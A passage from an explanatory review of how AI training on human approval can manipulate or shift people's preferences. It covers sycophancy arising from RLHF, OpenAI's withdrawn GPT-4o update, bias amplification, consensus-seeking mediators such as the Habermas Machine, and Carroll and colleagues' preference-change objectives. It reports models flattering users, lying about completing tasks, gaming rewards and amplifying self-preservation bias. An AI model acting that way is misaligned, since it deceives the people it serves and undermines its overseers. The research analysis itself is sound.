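where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

The trained model therefore endorses the belief with probability E[A e^(βr)] / Z, where E is an average over the base model's replies. The base model endorses it with probability E[A]. Since Z = E[e^(βr)], the difference is

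(E[A e^(βr)] − E[A] E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Sycophancy rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that replies endorsing the belief tend to have high values of e^(βr).

If the base model endorses the belief with probability p, the change can also be written as p(1 − p)(m_1 − m_0) / Z. Here m_1 is the average of e^(βr) among endorsing replies and m_0 is the average among correcting replies. For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

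β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of endorsing replies − mean reward of correcting replies)

Weak optimisation therefore makes the model more sycophantic if endorsing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones (the mean-gap condition). The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model nearly always corrects the belief, so weak optimisation barely changes how often such a model endorses it.

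In the flood example, suppose a resident wrongly says that her street can't flood, and the base model agrees in 20% of its replies. One invented reward function gives 1 to replies that agree and 0 to replies that correct her. Another gives 1 to corrections, 0 to nine in ten of the replies that agree, and 4 to the remaining tenth, which are especially charming.

| Strength of optimisation, β | Endorsement if endorsing earns 1, correcting 0 | Endorsement if correcting earns 1, and one endorsing reply in ten earns 4 |
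|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 99.5% |

In the last column, endorsing replies earn only 0.4 on average, so weak optimisation makes the model slightly more honest. Stronger optimisation favours the rare replies that earn 4 and makes the model far more sycophantic. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would miss this increase in sycophancy.

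The reward gap comes from the raters who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by pairing every endorsing reply with every correcting one and averaging the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing reply. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

The reward can favour correction even when endorsing replies win most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer an endorsing reply 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Balancing the data politically doesn't remove the bias toward agreement, because if raters like replies that agree with whoever is asking, the model can learn to agree with both sides.

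Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is more likely to believe the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up clicks are ratings of this kind. The conjecture is plausible but untested.

Researchers tested whether reward models favour sycophancy on factual questions to which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the output more sycophantic. On the rest, where corrections scored higher, it made the output less sycophantic, as the theory predicts. Human approval therefore doesn't always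 push a model towards sycophancy.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m_1 / m_0))

At β = 1, the penalty is 1 in the first invented case and about 0.85 in the second, and each brings endorsement back to 20%. The corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model. So in theory the correction preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from people's preferences.

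In practice, developers would need a reliable way to detect endorsement, which can be implicit, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes. They would also need to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for beliefs about flood risk but not for beliefs about how much a town ought to spend on it. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested how much of RLHF's benefit their correction preserves in a real model. The correction also only keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level, and the base model may already be quite sycophantic.

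### Sycophancy that comes before approval

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found this in three families of small open models. After every stage of training, they tested whether each model abandoned correct answers when users objected, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

Every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after the preference training that followed. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The largest rise was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions, which went from 84.8% to 92.0%.

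This is good evidence that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models. It is compatible with the covariance result, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours endorsement. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers chosen in the preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. However, the models had mostly learned sycophancy before preference training.

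The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so human approval may have had an earlier, indirect effect. Still, a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't by itself show that training on approval taught it to influence its judges. Showing that requires comparing the same model before and after such training, as Williams and Carroll did with simulated users.

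### Biases that come with better answers

A model can also affect its reward without flattering or deceiving anyone. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a model whose better answers happen to share an unwanted bias. Raters prefer those answers for their quality, but the comparisons record only which answer they chose, so the reward model learns to favour the bias too. In the flood example, suppose an agent writes most clearly when it recommends high spending. Residents who pick the clearest text would train the reward model to favour high spending, though their own views on spending hadn't changed.

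This makes the learning process riggable in Armstrong's sense. The model doesn't need to seek reward or know that it is in training.

The researchers deliberately trained such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When humans ranked the answers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

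RLHF then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it hadn't favoured the keyword for its own sake. The method also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation.

In other experiments, the bias grew even without a trigger phrase. When the biased answers were only slightly better, it still rose from 11% to 33% as the researchers picked the best of more candidates. It did not grow when both kinds of answer were equally good. Using independent reward models that penalized the keyword didn't prevent the growth, because they still scored the better answers higher, and those answers contained the keyword.

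The defences Hahm and colleagues tried mostly reduced the bias at the expense of quality. Three types of reward model designed to resist reward hacking gave these results with reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | Highest share of biased answers | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM, which tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features | 67% | 70% |
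| InfoRM, which limits the information the reward model can use | 59% | 64% |

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed much of the bias by the fifth round. By then, nearly all the new answers contained the keyword, so it no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. But answer quality also improved more slowly. The researchers' method for detecting tampering looks for answers that fall into two groups with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering model and 2 for an ordinary one, but its false positive rate was 56%, too high for practical use.

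It is still an open question whether ordinary training produces a strong link between bias and quality. Weaker links seem likely, since Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models trained on data about truthfulness had a political bias.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

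The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The covariance result would predict more sycophancy if the clicks rewarded agreement more than the main signal did. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. OpenAI's account doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused.

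The checks before release also relied partly on user approval, which is a poor way to detect problems in a model that has learned to please users. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

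Later models did better on OpenAI's own tests. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI said the model's new selectable personalities met or exceeded the company's internal standard for reducing sycophancy (Dataconomy, 2025). Users then complained that GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI made it warmer, with phrases such as "good question". OpenAI's tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that earlier versions of ChatGPT "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". Williams and Carroll's chatbot learned this behaviour in the booking task.

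These results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it. The results are less informative about targeted manipulation, because average scores can hide what a model does to a small group of users.

### Better ratings and lasting change

Williams and Carroll call their chatbot's learned behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user, for example in their values. The gambler in the therapy task already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot earned approval by giving it. The traveller believed a lie about a booking and would eventually have found out. Both cases are manipulation, but neither requires a change in the user's preferences. The simulated users existed only for the length of a conversation, so they couldn't have shown lasting change.

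Yang and colleagues cite studies in which talking to sycophantic models made people more extreme in their attitudes, more overconfident and more dependent on AI. Those studies measured the effects of sycophantic models, not of training on approval. To show that such training causes lasting change, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with user ratings and one without, randomly assign people to use one or the other, and compare what the two groups want months after they stop. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial with a similar design, but they didn't use users' approval to make the model seek relationships.

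In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Like a longer horizon in a recommender system, this should discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

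## What happens when an AI is rewarded for bringing a group to consensus?

A chatbot trained on ratings only has to satisfy one person at a time. Other AI systems try to write a statement that a whole group will endorse despite their disagreements. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups that used it ended up less divided. An agent could produce this result by learning to change people's minds to get its reward, but the Habermas Machine was rewarded for something slightly different.

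### How the system writes a statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK for *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* and put them in 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the group's opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft. Unlike an ordinary RLHF reward model, which gives a draft the same score whoever reads it, this one could predict that a draft would please one member and annoy another.

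To combine the members' scores, u_1 to u_n, into a single score for the group, the researchers used a formula from welfare economics:

W_α = ((1/n) × Σ_i u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the average score. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit W is the score of the least satisfied member, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The system showed the group the draft with the highest W.

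In the flood example, a share of 0.5 gives the best average and also does the most for the least satisfied resident, so both extremes of the formula lead to it. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules in either average or lowest agreement, so something similar may have happened in the experiments.

Their main system used the average. On about half the questions, members started out on different sides, and in 41% of those cases the system wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. A statement could achieve this by being so bland that anyone would accept it, so the researchers tested for that by leaving some members' opinions out of the drafting without saying so. Those members rated the quality of the result about the same as the others did, but their agreement with it was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements did depend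 on what the group had written.

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It keeps the earlier system's drafting model and personal reward model but replaces the average with a simulated election. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, then picks the winner.

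The machine repeats this process to produce several statements, and the members themselves rank them. They then write private critiques of the winner, the machine drafts revised statements in response, and the members vote again. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other.

### What happened to the groups

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues ran 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training, plus a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this is weak evidence of how the machine would do against professionals. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

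Neither side could revise its statements in that contest. In the main experiments, where the machine could, groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, revised statements ranked higher when the machine was given the critiques than when it wasn't, so the improvement didn't come only from a second attempt.

Before and after each session, members also rated fixed positions such as "taxes are too high". The researchers defined group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and it scores 60 if one more person joins the majority. Across the main experiments, with 1,692 people, group agreement rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority on each question. In one set of groups, the share that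 were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

As a comparison, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Their group agreement didn't change.

The mediated groups moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Where members initially disagreed, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The pull towards the majority may be stronger than it looks from these figures. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, the minority would grow more often, because the majority has more members who could switch.

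The machine didn't ignore minorities, however. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree", using a model that turns text into numbers. They then estimated how much each side's opinions had contributed to the statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and received 29% of the weight in the initial statements, then 36% in the revised ones. (A statement with these weights still leans towards the majority.)

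Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine in three weekly sessions, with every group discussing the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for a shift towards encouraging national pride, from 42% to 57%, and opinions on Brexit didn't change.

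### What did the machine earn reward for?

Tessler and colleagues collected several measures that could have served as a reward. They fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that members had rated as high in quality, and trained the reward model mainly on how members ranked statements. They didn't train either model on the positions members held after the session, so the system wasn't rewarded for the convergence they observed.

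The machine picks a statement after each member has written down an opinion, and it looks for the draft that should do best given those opinions. It picks the initial statement without considering how that statement will affect the critiques or the next vote. An initial statement that made people more receptive to the revised one would get no extra credit for it.

Some incentive to influence people probably remains, because members rank statements after reading them. A draft that persuades someone as they read gets a higher rank, and the reward model can learn to favour the wording that persuaded them. The influence is rewarded immediately, as sycophancy is. The machine has limited scope to exploit this, since it only chooses among 16 drafts from a model trained on quality. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model would optimise much more strongly for persuasive wording. Bakker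 and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system capable of persuasion could learn to present arguments manipulatively, though they hadn't trained theirs to persuade anyone.

A small change in training would make the incentive much stronger. Suppose the agent in the flood example must choose between two drafts. One proposes a share of 0.5 and changes nobody's mind. The other proposes 0.8 and describes flood damage so one-sidedly that the residents at 0.1 and 0.2 move to 0.6.

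| Draft | Agreement by opinions already stated | Agreement by opinions after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes 0.5, nobody moves | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Proposes 0.8, two residents move to 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

An agent picks the fair compromise if it is scored on the opinions people have already stated, but the one-sided draft if it is scored on their opinions after the discussion. If these are its only options, the second score gives it an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Someone could switch to the second score with good intentions, since agreement after a discussion sounds like a better measure of success than a prediction made beforehand.

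Developers could also create the incentive without rewriting the reward. They might train the initial and revised statements together, so that the initial one gets credit for the final vote. Or they might build several versions of the machine and keep the one whose groups converge most. They would then be selecting for convergence, even though no version was trained on it.

### Why did opinions converge?

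Vague wording can explain why people endorse a statement, but it can't easily explain why members' ratings converged, because they rated fixed positions that didn't depend on the machine's wording. Independent raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'.

Perhaps people learned from one another's reasons. The more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the better the other members' original positions predicted that member's final position. But people who only read one another's opinions saw the same reasons and didn't converge. Reasons may be more persuasive when organised into a single text, or writing a critique may make people think harder. The effect probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI, since groups converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

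Social pressure seems less likely in groups whose members never meet. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people don't always notice pressure, and a text presented as the group's opinion gives a dissenter a good idea of where everyone else stands. Better evidence against social pressure is that groups shown more majority-leaning statements were not noticeably more likely to move towards the majority.

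The machine might also have steered people towards views it picked up in training. This would explain why separate groups moved in the same direction, but so would arguments that most people find convincing. Tessler and colleagues tested for steering by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (estimate 0.11, standard error 0.07). This is only modest evidence against steering, because the estimate is compatible with a real effect, and the test could miss a bias that was the same in every group or that came from leaving out certain arguments.

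In these experiments, everything that might have changed a member's mind happened between the same two ratings. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) added a rating between individual reflection and group discussion. In the study, 1,173 people in the US read about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated it on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a neutral chatbot that asked questions, some answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three with no AI mediator, and gave a final rating.

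| Preparation | Average shift before discussion | Average shift from start to finish | Narrowing of the gap within groups during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The people who watched the video had no obvious reason to change their minds, so their shift of about 0.24 points is probably noise in how people answer. The chatbot's users shifted 0.18 points more than that before anyone had heard from the rest of the group, which rules out pressure from other members as the cause. During the discussion, the chatbot's users moved less than the video watchers, by 0.55 points compared with 0.70, and the total shifts were nearly identical. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance.

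Opinions within groups drew closer in all three conditions, so convergence doesn't require an AI mediator. Opinions converged most among the chatbot's users, but the difference between them and the video watchers is small enough to be due to chance. Tessler and colleagues' unmediated groups may have failed to converge because their members could read one another's opinions but couldn't reply.

Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer anyone. People could have moved equally far in different directions, so it's more reassuring that they moved in the same direction in all three conditions. The researchers had told this chatbot to be neutral and had not rewarded it for agreement.

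The study also shows how taking the first measurement too late could hide an agent's influence. If a developer had first recorded opinions just before the group discussion, the data would have missed the shift of 0.42, and the chatbot would have seemed to change opinions less than the video did. This could matter in practice because Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI could coach people individually before they deliberate, though they acknowledge that this carries an added risk of manipulation.

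### Is consensus the right target?

Some critics object to rewarding consensus even if the agent manipulates nobody. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who only interact with a machine aren't deliberating at all. He thinks people come to understand what others value, and learn to respect them, through the friction of arguing face to face. Tessler and colleagues' 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether members came to trust or empathise with each other. Sætra therefore thinks the machine may produce only an illusion of consensus, in which people agree on wording but the underlying conflict remains. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe the machine is neutral.

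Habermas's theory may not support consensus as a target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes an argument by the critic Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Volpe reads him as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion.

The machine's defenders reply that they are looking for common ground, which is weaker than consensus. Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another would qualify. People can also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, and they remain free to reject it. The defenders concede that the format does little to build trust or empathy, but say it's an open question whether large-scale deliberation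 needs them.

This is a good answer to the charge that the machine must hide disagreement. But the machine's reward is still predicted endorsement, whatever its designers mean by common ground. A statement that records a conflict accurately will win only if the members like it at least as much as one that blurs it. In small groups, this seems to have worked reasonably well. Tessler and colleagues warn that in much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that people can inspect.

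Zaghouani proposes changing the reward to give credit for covering every cluster of opinion and representing minority clusters, and to penalize leaving out important critiques. Each statement would also have to name a conflict that the group hasn't resolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the final text. Nobody has yet tested the whole design. The added terms have the advantage of comparing the statement with what people wrote, so an agent couldn't raise its score on them by changing minds afterwards. However, they rely on automated measures of similarity between texts, which an agent could learn to satisfy with superficial mentions.

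### Protecting the people who disagree

Another approach keeps agreement as the target but changes whose agreement counts. Suppose a different town has five residents with ideal shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Maximising average agreement leads to a proposal of 0.1, which gives an average of 0.82 but leaves the last resident's agreement at only 0.2. Maximising the lowest resident's agreement leads to a proposal of 0.5, which raises the minimum to 0.6 but lowers the average to 0.62.

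Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply this second rule as the system writes. They point out that the Habermas Machine holds its election only after drafting the candidates, so if no draft represents a minority's view well, no voting rule can fix that. In their method, a language model stands in for each participant, and the system builds the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, searching for the text whose lowest score among the participants is as high as possible. By that standard, it did better than the Habermas Machine. However, each score is the probability that a stand-in model would produce the text, and a person might not endorse what their stand-in would write.

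They also offer a form of proportional representation that chooses among statements by lottery. Suppose four residents want statement A and one wants statement B, and each values their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. If p is the probability of publishing A, the method maximises the product of everyone's expected satisfaction:

p × p × p × p × (1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 0.8, so the lone resident's statement has a 20% chance of being published. No subgroup could do better using only its own share of the probability, a property called the ex-ante core. Maximising the average would mean publishing A every time. The lottery is fair in advance, but a town that needs a single policy may struggle to defend the draw if the unpopular statement wins.

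These rules specify how to weigh people's preferences, but not when to measure them. If a developer measured agreement after the discussion, protecting the least satisfied member could even give the agent a larger reward for persuading that person than averaging would. In the second town, suppose the agent persuades the resident at 0.9 to accept 0.2. Under the average rule, the best achievable score rises from 0.82 to 0.96. Under the protective rule, it rises from 0.60 to 0.95, because the agent can now propose 0.15, which is within 0.05 of everyone's preference.

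### When the voters are copies of the model

Agreement among a model's own answers is the simplest case to study, because researchers can check the answers. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained models to be more consistent about which tasks they can do. A model invented tasks and judged each one eight times as feasible or infeasible. Its reward was the share of judgements that matched the majority. The model began to invent tasks that were too simple or too complex, since it could judge those consistently. After Kale and Dhami added filters to remove such tasks, the models' consistency improved on the researchers' tests. A mediator that could choose a group's agenda might similarly raise agreement by avoiding any topic on which people disagree.

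Rahman and colleagues supplied the questions in their majority-vote experiments, so the model could raise agreement only by changing its answers. It eventually earned full reward by answering 0 to every science problem.

Under majority vote, even a small lead can grow. An answer of 0 also fits the format of nearly any problem, which is probably how the habit spread from one problem to the next. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Once every sample agrees, all the answers earn 1, so the model gets no signal to change back.

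The collapse isn't inevitable. A small Llama model that had failed to improve under majority vote did improve after Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked reasoning, and adding extra mathematical pre-training improved it further.

The switch to 0 was clearly not a legitimate change of mind, because the problems have right answers. But it isn't evidence of how human preferences respond to an agent. The voters were samples from a single model, and each training update changed all of them at once. People have their own memories and interests, and an agent would have to win them over through what it says and does. There is also no answer key for what people want, and no calculation gives the right share of a town's fund to spend on flood defences. If all five residents came to say 0, we couldn't tell from their answers whether the agent had manipulated them or given them good reasons.

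## Which preferences should count when the agent can change them?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with this case because the assistant can't honour both requests. In their harder version, the assistant has learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and sincerely approving of the assistant, although the Alice who gave the original instruction would have been horrified.

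Anyone who writes an objective for this assistant has to decide which Alice's verdict counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find a flaw in each. Some reward the agent for influence that seems undesirable, and others are so cautious that the agent often does nothing. They also prove that once someone has chosen how to score a whole history, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, as long as the state includes the history. Standard training methods then apply, but the proof doesn't show which way of scoring to choose.

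### Eight objectives

In the table, R_θ is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person starts in θ_0, is in θ_t at step t and ends in θ_H. Each sum over t covers all steps.

| Objective | What the agent looks for | Why it appeals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest Σ_t R_θt | The person living through each moment judges it | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
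| Final reward | Highest Σ_t R_θH | People often judge best in hindsight | It converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Highest Σ_t R_θ0 | Ignoring later preferences seems to remove any reason to change them | The reluctant poet, and lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Highest Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given π_noop) R_θ | It follows the changes that would have happened anyway | The reluctant poet again, and clickbait |
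| Constrained real-time reward | Highest Σ_t R_θt among policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | It allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | Highest R_θt for the current step | The agent ignores what it could gain later by changing someone | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Highest Σ_t R_θ* for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences may be the right one | Somebody has to choose θ* |
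| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable θ rates at least as high as inaction, with no unused room for improvement | No version of the person loses because the agent exists | It allows only inaction for Bob and Diana |

Developers already use rough versions of several of these objectives, mostly without having chosen them. RLHF, for example, is close to final reward if each word counts as a step, because annotators judge a reply after reading all of it. If each reply counts as a step, RLHF is close to myopic reward.

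The best-known version of privileged reward is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The agent would serve the preferences people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can reach that state and report on it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any learning method could recover such preferences from the biased, inconsistent feedback people give.

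### The reluctant poet

Initial reward scores the agent only on what the person wanted at the start. This removes the direct incentive to manipulate the person, but the agent may still change what they want. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In one example, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

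In the paper, Derek the poet rates his life at −10 per step. To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose that ambitious Derek rates a poet's life at 10 per step, and that both rate life without poetry at 0. Ten steps as a poet then score 100 by Derek's initial preferences and −100 by his preferences as a poet. An assistant that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It would do the same if the poet rated his life at −1,000 per step, because the score uses only Derek's initial preferences.

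The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops. Derek gives up poetry and, ambitious again, approves of the whole miserable period in hindsight.

An agent that maximizes real-time reward, which fails badly with Bob, doesn't change Derek's preferences. That result is debatable. Carroll and colleagues label the poet's fate undesirable but accept that readers may object, and some people would rather have written the poems than been happy.

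### Lock-in

The other danger of initial reward is lock-in, where the agent entrenches the preferences a person held at one time and resists or ignores later changes of mind. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function. The best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he recovers, the agent will convert him back against his current wishes.

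Lock-in can also block a change that would have benefited someone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns even if he was about to question them. In the cooking game, a robot serving someone who likes only plates has a reason to stop that person from putting an onion in a pot, because they might discover they enjoy it.

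Periodically retraining the agent on fresh preferences may not help, because someone the agent has kept in one state will probably ask to stay there.

The term "value lock-in" comes from writing about whole societies, where it means that advanced AI permanently fixes a civilisation's values. Carroll and colleagues use it for a single person over the course of an interaction. In both uses, the worry is that people lose the chance to find out they were wrong.

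### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids picking a favourite among a person's possible selves. For each cognitive state θ, let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π by the reward function R_θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

A state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. Inaction always passes the test, since the test compares each policy with inaction. To avoid settling for inaction when a better policy exists, the ParetoUD objective selects a passing policy that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another.

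The rule works best in the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves would agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the agent to encourage either career, but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

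It also has the technical advantage that each self compares two policies on its own scale, so nobody has to decide how many points on one Bob's scale equal one point on the other's. Multiplying all of one self's scores by 20 was enough to change the choice of Armstrong's agent, but it has no effect here.

But the rule requires agreement among all the people that one person could become, so any of them can veto an action. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content. Tired Diana vetoes being nudged off the couch, so her personal trainer never does anything. *Constructive Alignment* objects that a rule which always permits inaction would often recommend it in practice.

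Some vetoes are based on mistakes. Suppose a resident in the flood example will choose a share of 0.2 if the agent does nothing and 0.5 if it shows her an accurate flood map. Before seeing the map, she considers 0.5 the worse outcome, so the rule forbids the agent from showing it to her unless her earlier self also values being well informed.

Unanimity can also permit influence that looks bad. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so the agent can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of him prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so ParetoUD permits the scare. Yet his own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, mostly because he now worries. Each version compares the two outcomes with its own level of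 worry held fixed, so the added worry doesn't count against the plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another.

### Could an agent remove the selves that object?

An agent that needs unanimous approval might try to get rid of the dissenters. Carroll and colleagues don't examine this possibility, but the following analysis builds on their definitions.

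If the designers apply the rule once, to the agent's whole plan, the agent can't escape the veto of a self that objects by never producing that self. Every self that some policy could produce has a veto, whether or not the agent follows that policy. The person's starting self always has one too.

Problems arise if designers apply the rule repeatedly, each time updating the list of selves the person could still become. Suppose the system can invite Bob to a friendly discussion group that would leave him permanently more curious about conspiracies. Natural Bob and all his possible later selves rate the invitation at 0, the same as doing nothing. The rule requires only that a policy be at least as good as inaction, so it allows the invitation.

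| | Natural Bob | Curious Bob | Conspiracy theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
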